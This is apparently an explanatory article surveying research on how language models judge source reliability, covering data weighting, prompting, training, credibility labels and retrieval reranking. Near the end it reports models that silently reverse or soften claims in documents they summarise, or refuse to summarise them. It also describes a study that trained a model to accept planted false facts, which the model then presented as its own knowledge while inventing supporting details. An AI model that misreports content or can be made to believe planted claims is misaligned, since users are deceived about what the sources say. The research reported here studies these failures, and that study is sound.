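*On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (Du, Zhao and Li, June 2026), a study of image classifiers, proved that weights can collapse onto a single example when they add up to 1 within a batch. An example gains weight if its gradient matches the target's better than the batch's weighted average does. As the best-matching examples gain weight, they raise that average, and examples that were above it fall below and start to lose weight. If the degree of match stayed constant, the best-matching example would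 eventually have all the weight.

In practice the match changes as the model learns, and the collapse is only partial. In the researchers' experiments, one image in a batch of 64 or 256 had between a twentieth and a quarter of the total weight. They measure the effect by the effective batch size, 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. If one of 64 images has a quarter of the weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective batch size is about 14, so the model learns roughly as if the batch contained 14 images. The estimates used to update the weights become noisier too.

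The simplest version of the method did no better than training without weights. Using larger batches and giving the weighting network more information about each image, such as how it compares with the rest of the data, together raised accuracy by an average of 5.49% over training without selection. Either change alone brought little or no improvement. Nobody has shown how severe the problem is in language models. DataRater may suffer less from it, because its final filter uses only the order of the scores and gives every text it keeps the same weight.

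A second difficulty is that the signal from the target set shrinks as the model learns it. The metagradients in the worked example start at 0.5 and halve with each step, because they are proportional to the error that remains on the target. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) analyses this effect when some training labels are wrong. It proves that, for very wide networks and two clearly separated classes, the weights of correctly labelled examples first rise to 1 and those of mislabelled examples fall to 0. The mislabelled examples stay at 0 until the model has nearly learned the target set. After that, small errors in the calculation can outweigh the remaining signal, and mislabelled examples may regain some weight. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the weights of mislabelled examples drifted slightly upwards late in training. It therefore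 makes sense to stop updating the weights once the model has learned the target set, or to use a target set that is hard to learn.

### Good for what?

In the worked example, source A was the good source only because the target was 1. If the target is −1, the same calculation gives B a weight of 1.5 and A a weight of 0.5, and the target loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125 just as before. The calculation uses no other information about which source is right, so the target loss can be low even when the target is wrong.

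A partly wrong target set has a milder effect. Suppose seven of ten target examples correctly give 1 and three mistakenly give −1. The average target loss is lowest when the parameter is 0.4, and repeated steps bring the weights to 1.4 for A and 0.6 for B. Source B is always wrong but keeps a considerable weight, because the target loss counts the three mistakes as correct.

A target set can also be biased even if it contains no errors. Suppose a website is accurate about physics but unreliable about medicine, and the target set covers only physics. Training on the site's physics pages lowers the loss on the target set, so those pages gain weight. If the developer gives the whole site one weight, its medical pages gain as much. If a formula sets the weights from features of the text, the medical pages may still gain weight because they share the site's style. Separate weights for each page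 avoid this problem, but the target set still contains no evidence about the medical pages. A page's weight also applies to everything on it, so raising the weight of an article with nine useful facts and one falsehood can increase the influence of all ten claims.

Methods without an explicit target set still have a target, which is easy to overlook. The Olmo classifier's target was conversations and simple explanations, and the Olmo mixture's was the test questions. Both are reasonable for a helpful assistant, but a page that clearly explains a popular misconception could do well under either. Of the targets described here, the reward-model study's comes closest to truth, because some of its mathematics pairs contrast a correct answer with an incorrect one.

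Mathematics is unusually easy because software can often check the answer. For news or medicine, a developer might use experts' ratings of outlets, but these are a stand-in for accuracy. Individual questions with carefully checked answers would be a better target. They should include subjects on which popular text is often wrong, so that a source can't gain weight by repeating the majority view. The target loss also needs checking. Driss and colleagues tested their weights on examples that had not influenced them, but those examples came from the same collections as the target and would share its biases. A test set that different people compile from different evidence would be more likely to expose those biases.

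## How can models be made to weigh sources better?

A developer can change how a finished model treats sources by giving it instructions in the prompt, training it further, or choosing which documents it reads. Choosing the documents has produced the largest measured gains. Most of the successful methods use a judgement of reliability that comes from outside the model, so their results depend on how good that judgement is.

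### Asking the model to consider the source

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Ashkinaze and colleagues tried several on the models in Learn2Discern. In one, they told the model to rate the news site first and then change its answer more if the site was reliable. Source discernment rose to 0.089, compared with 0.019 to 0.060 for the 13 models without such help. By the same simplified calculation as before, reliable sites would change the answer about 9 percentage points more often than unreliable ones, which is a small difference for a model explicitly told to treat them differently.

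Another prompt described the task as Bayesian updating, with the model's first answer as its prior belief and the site's reliability as the strength of the new evidence. This also improved source discernment, but the models updated too much overall and gave up correct answers more often, so their truth discernment fell. The prompt may have encouraged excessive updating by calling for "significant" changes after reliable sources without specifying how large a change the evidence justified.

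Models kept more of their correct answers when a further prompt told them to decide whether their first answer was right and, if so, to keep it. This instruction doesn't help when a model is confidently wrong, and may even lead it to ignore a good source. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend adding instructions like these to search systems. They are very easy to add, but developers should measure how often they make a model abandon a correct answer as well as how well it ranks sources.

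General advice to be balanced helps even less. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three models documents that disagreed about a subject and asked for a short report. They measured the share of the report's claims that one document supported and another contradicted. Without advice about disagreement, the share was between 51% and 54%. Asking the models to hedge lowered it by only one or two points, and a longer list of rules raised it from 54% to 56% in Qwen3 32B. These results may partly reflect how the share is measured, because a sentence such as "A reports X, but B reports Y" can count as two contested claims even though it describes the disagreement fairly.

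Pointing out specific conflicts worked better. On TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, Liu and colleagues had each model answer from ten web pages, showed it where the pages disagreed with its answer, and asked it to answer again. GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy rose from 82.6% to 85.03%. When they also had a model rate how trustworthy each page was, accuracy reached 85.19%, a further gain of about one correct answer in 600 questions. This gives little reason to expect much from a model's own trust ratings, but it was a brief trial with one model and doesn't show that they are useless.

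One failure suggests why. Asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore, a model first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal. After seeing the conflicts, it switched to the wrong answer because "multiple authoritative documents" supported it. The model had counted official-looking pages without checking whether they were right.

### Training a model to ignore copies

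Prompts that warned models about repetition also fell short, so Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether a claim appeared once or twice. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one of the claims was repeated. The training loss had two parts:

- how far the student's answer probabilities differed from the teacher's when neither model saw a repeated claim (a weight of 0.2)
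- how far the student's probabilities on the prompt *with* the repetition differed from the teacher's on the prompt *without* it (a weight of 0.8)

The larger part removes the effect of repetition, and the smaller part preserves the student model's preferences among sources. Training used 1,500 pairs of conflicting descriptions, with newspapers and private individuals as sources. The test used different invented people and places, with government agencies and social media users as sources, and added a prompt asking the model to consider credibility. All figures are in percentage points.

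| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before → after | Preference for the agency without repetition, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Agency against a claim with no source | 45.9 → 9.55 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| Agency against a social media user | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

In the first row, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. The method also worked for types of source absent from training, which suggests the model had learned something general about repetition. But the researchers tried it on only one small model, with claims laid out in tables and two possible answers.

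The teacher's preferences set the target, so this training can't correct a bad ranking. A model that favored a dishonest agency before training would favor it more consistently afterward. Removing exact duplicates would have worked just as well in this experiment. On the real web, a system also has to distinguish copies from agreement between independent sources, because that agreement is evidence it should keep.

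*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) proposes training for that distinction directly. Its reward models score an agent's whole search, including whether the sources are independent and how the answer handles their disagreements. Ordinary searches contain few of the harder cases, so these must be added to the training data deliberately.

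### Labels and track records

If a model can't judge a source well, a developer can label each document with its credibility. In an early attempt, *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) rated documents as high, medium or low in credibility. One of their tests used 480 multiple-choice questions about the news, with both real articles and fake ones that language models had written, which were labelled "low". In some cases, the fake articles outnumbered the real ones.

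| Model | Correct without labels | Correct with labels |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 23.1% | 40.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 43.0% | 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4% | 31.5% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to use labels | | 61.3% |

Models that had not been trained to use the labels used them poorly, and the largest Llama model did worse with them than without them. Pan and colleagues then trained models on about 15,000 examples whose answers explained how the labels affected the conclusion. The trained version of Mistral did almost twice as well as the ordinary one. Its training labels were based on how closely a text matched the question, not on who wrote it, so the model had learned to follow labels regardless of what they measured. These models are old, and the test labels were always right about which articles were fake, which nobody could guarantee in a real system.

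A track record is harder to fake than a label. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sees other AI agents' answers to a question, along with their answers to earlier questions. Small models trained only to get the final answer right mostly ignored this history. When the researchers swapped the agents' roles in the test, so that the agent with the good record was wrong and the one with the bad record was right, Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. It would have fallen much further if the model had relied on the record.

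One remedy splits the task in two. The model first sees only the agents' history, describes how reliable each agent has been and names the best one. It then gets the new question and the agents' current answers, with its own description in place of the history. This makes it judge the agents before a persuasive answer can distract it. In a test with one agent that was always right and three that gave subtly wrong answers, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 84.4% to 97.8%, and GPT-5.2 from 85.6% to 88.9%. Neither model needed training for this. The test had only 90 questions, so GPT-5.2's gain amounts to three answers.

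The gain came with a new weakness, which appeared when Zhou and colleagues swapped the roles again. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped by more than 40% because it now followed the agent with the good record even when that agent was wrong. The main test couldn't reveal this weakness because its best agent never made a mistake. Web sources are also harder to assess than these agents, which had all answered the same earlier questions.

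### Weighting what the model retrieves

A search system can apply reliability before the model reads anything. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used about the simplest possible rule:

score = similarity to the question × reliability of the type of source

A search system can rank documents by multiplying each one's similarity to the query by its source's reliability. A forum post with a similarity of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.5 would score 0.45, and would rank below a health agency's page with a similarity of 0.7 and a reliability of 0.9, which would score 0.63. In a test on 120 health documents, the share of suitable documents among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. However, the collection was tiny, and its metadata revealed which sources had low credibility. A site that successfully posed as a health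 agency would also get the agency's reliability score.

Someone still has to choose the reliability figures. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate them by comparing the sources with one another:

1. Give every source the same weight, and have a model answer a set of factual questions from each source's documents separately.
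2. For each question, pick the answer with the most weight behind it.
3. Set each source's reliability to the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out questions it doesn't cover.
4. Turn the reliabilities into new weights, and repeat from step 2 until they settle.

With N sources, a source with reliability w gets a weight of N × w − 1. In one of the researchers' examples, six sources were asked when a television series would return. Two with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 gave November 2018, one with 0.89 gave November 2017, and three had no answer. A simple majority picks 2018. The weighted vote picks 2017, the correct answer, because its one source has a weight of about 4.3, while the two for 2018 have weights of about 0.6 and 0.9.

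Choosing sources by reliability alone gave less accurate answers than also checking that they covered the subject. With 1,000 simulated sources, consulting the four most reliable gave the right answer only 68.9% of the time, because some had nothing on the subject. Consulting the four most reliable sources that did cover it raised this to 76.8%. Using all 1,000 gave 78.0% but required more than 100 times as much text.

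Hwang and colleagues also tested the estimates on real claims by two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news. The estimated shares of true claims were 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0%, compared with 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8% in fact-checks. This is a good match, but the system checked the claims against Google News, where it may have found the fact-checkers' own articles. The researchers expect the method to work less well on specialised topics, where there is little to compare. The method also begins with a majority vote, so if most sources repeat a myth, a source that corrects it will lose weight.

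### Giving the model only good evidence

Restricting a model to trusted material makes a much larger difference. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna and Yan, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims rated by the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The models had to predict each claim's rating, one of six from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Their scores are given as macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights each rating equally.

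Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on their own. Longer reasoning added 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models often failed to find useful pages, even though PolitiFact's articles were online. When the researchers instead gave the models the most relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact articles, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

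The curated summaries came from the same organisation whose ratings the models had to predict, so the test came close to giving the models the answers. It shows that models can use a trusted source when a system finds the right passage for them, but not that they can recognise such a source among others or do as well on a claim that nobody has checked. These limits may not matter for a narrow service with good reference material, but a general assistant needs to answer questions that no curated collection covers.

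### Trust without truth

Training can also make a model trust a source far more than it should. Sutradhar and Roger deliberately trained Qwen3 8B to believe whatever appears in a marked section of its prompt. The model then usually acted on new false facts placed there, without mentioning where they came from.

One of the false claims tested was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The trained model often presented such claims as its own knowledge, made up supporting details and dismissed the truth as outdated. Sutradhar and Roger also examined which words the model's internal activity pointed towards as it answered. False claims brought up words such as "false" and "wrong" in the original model, but hardly did in the trained one. The trained model's belief was weaker when a user pushed back. The experiments used fairly small models and were meant to test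 how models behave when they hold a false belief, not to improve assistants.

This training would have worked the same way whether or not the marked section was accurate. The same would be true if a developer taught a model to trust a "verified" label or a favoured database. Such training is useful if the label is accurate, but it would also let anyone who could write in the trusted place plant a belief in the model without making a convincing case for it.

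### What developers ask of their models

Developers do ask their models to judge sources, though in general terms. In its constitution, which sets out how Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks for good judgement about material that enters a conversation. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool, but should be sceptical of content from unreliable websites. In its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to treat instructions inside web pages and files as information, not as orders. It also asks them to describe the significant views on disputed topics fairly, especially those that reliable sources support.

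The rule about instructions doesn't solve the problem that Learn2Discern measures, because a model can ignore a command hidden in a web page and still use the false statistic beside it in its answer. The other rules are relevant, but they don't specify how much a claim from a given newspaper should affect an answer, so it is hard to tell when a model has broken them.

None of the experiments described here was designed to test compliance. GPT-5's source discernment of 0.032 is hard to reconcile with a preference for reliable sources, and most users would get its unaided performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Claude model in the same test, is older than the current constitution, so its results can't show whether newer models follow it. A proper test would turn the developer's wording into predictions about particular sources and claims, then check them on the model that is supposed to follow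 that wording.

### The costs of scepticism

A model can become too hard to convince. Suppose an event has just happened, and a model that hasn't heard of it gives it a probability of 5%. A source that is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions then reports it. The report should raise the odds from 1:19 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. If the model treats the source as only 60% reliable, the probability rises to just 7%, and the model will probably tell the user that the event didn't happen. This would defeat the purpose of search, which is largely to supply information newer than the model. Models can also start to doubt well-known facts, as when fabricated citations made them reject true claims more often.

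Scepticism causes a different problem when a user only wants to know what a document contains. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim the model agreed with and the other made a conflicting claim. The researchers asked models to summarise the documents and measured how much less often the summaries were faithful when the model disagreed. A summary that reported the claim accurately and added a separate disclaimer counted as faithful.

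Every aligned model tested had a gap. The gap was 7.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 26.1 for the 70-billion-parameter version and 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some models softened "confirmed" to "claims", and some reversed the document's claims without telling the reader. In Tulu 3 70B, training on preferences between pairs of answers raised the rate of such reversals from 6.2% to 46.9% on health, science and social topics. Claude's usual failure on these topics was to refuse, which at least lets the user see that something is missing.

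Claude did worse when asked to reason first. It faithfully summarised only 42.4% of the documents it should have *agreed* with, partly because it treated correct but counterintuitive claims as suspect and described them as parody or thought experiments. In these tests, Claude failed because it disagreed with the content, not because it rated the source as unreliable. The results are still a warning to developers who train models to resist misinformation. When Zahraei and colleagues removed safety examples from a smaller model's training data, its gap on safety-related topics shrank by 7.5 points.

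An instruction to summarise faithfully helped most models but made five of fifteen worse. It stopped Gemma 3 12B from adding the disclaimers that had let it report a claim while openly disagreeing with it. Changing the training data worked better. When the researchers rebuilt the preference pairs so that faithful summaries were preferred, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. A model needs to learn that it can report a claim without endorsing it.

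### Who decides which institutions deserve trust?

Every remedy that favours reliable sources needs a way to decide which sources are reliable. In Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's system, the developer sets the reliability figures. DeVerna and Yan's database relies on PolitiFact's judgement, while Hwang and colleagues' method relies on whichever answer has the most support. Schuster and colleagues' training method preserves the model's existing ranking of sources, so it keeps whatever preferences the model picked up from its data.

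Schuster and colleagues decline to recommend ranking sources by type. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but warn that lobbyists and governments can capture institutions, and that members of marginalised groups may describe their own situation more accurately than an official body does. Such a ranking also fails in obvious cases. In a 1951 study they cite, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, but a model that always ranked newspapers above individuals would choose *Pravda*.

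Politics makes it harder to agree on how models should weigh sources. In the PolitiFact study, NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the sources cited by the search models as credible, but the mix leaned left, even with PolitiFact excluded. Stanford's account doesn't establish whether the models, the search tools or the supply of reliable reporting caused the lean. Developers who added right-leaning outlets to correct it might lower the average reliability of the sources, but they would lose many users' confidence if they did nothing.

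Accuracy on questions with checkable answers is the fairest basis for ranking sources, because people who disagree about a newspaper's politics can still agree on whether it got a date or a statistic right. Sources should be rated separately on each subject, since a ministry may publish good trade figures and misleading accounts of its own conduct. Developers should publish the ratings they use so that outsiders can challenge them. But many of the questions people care about most have no answer that everyone accepts, and on those a developer has to make a choice that some users will reject.

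A ranking also needs regular updates. Hwang and colleagues warn that a trusted source can suddenly publish many falsehoods, for example after someone hacks its account. Until the system updated its estimate of the source's reliability, it would give those falsehoods a high weight based on the source's past accuracy.
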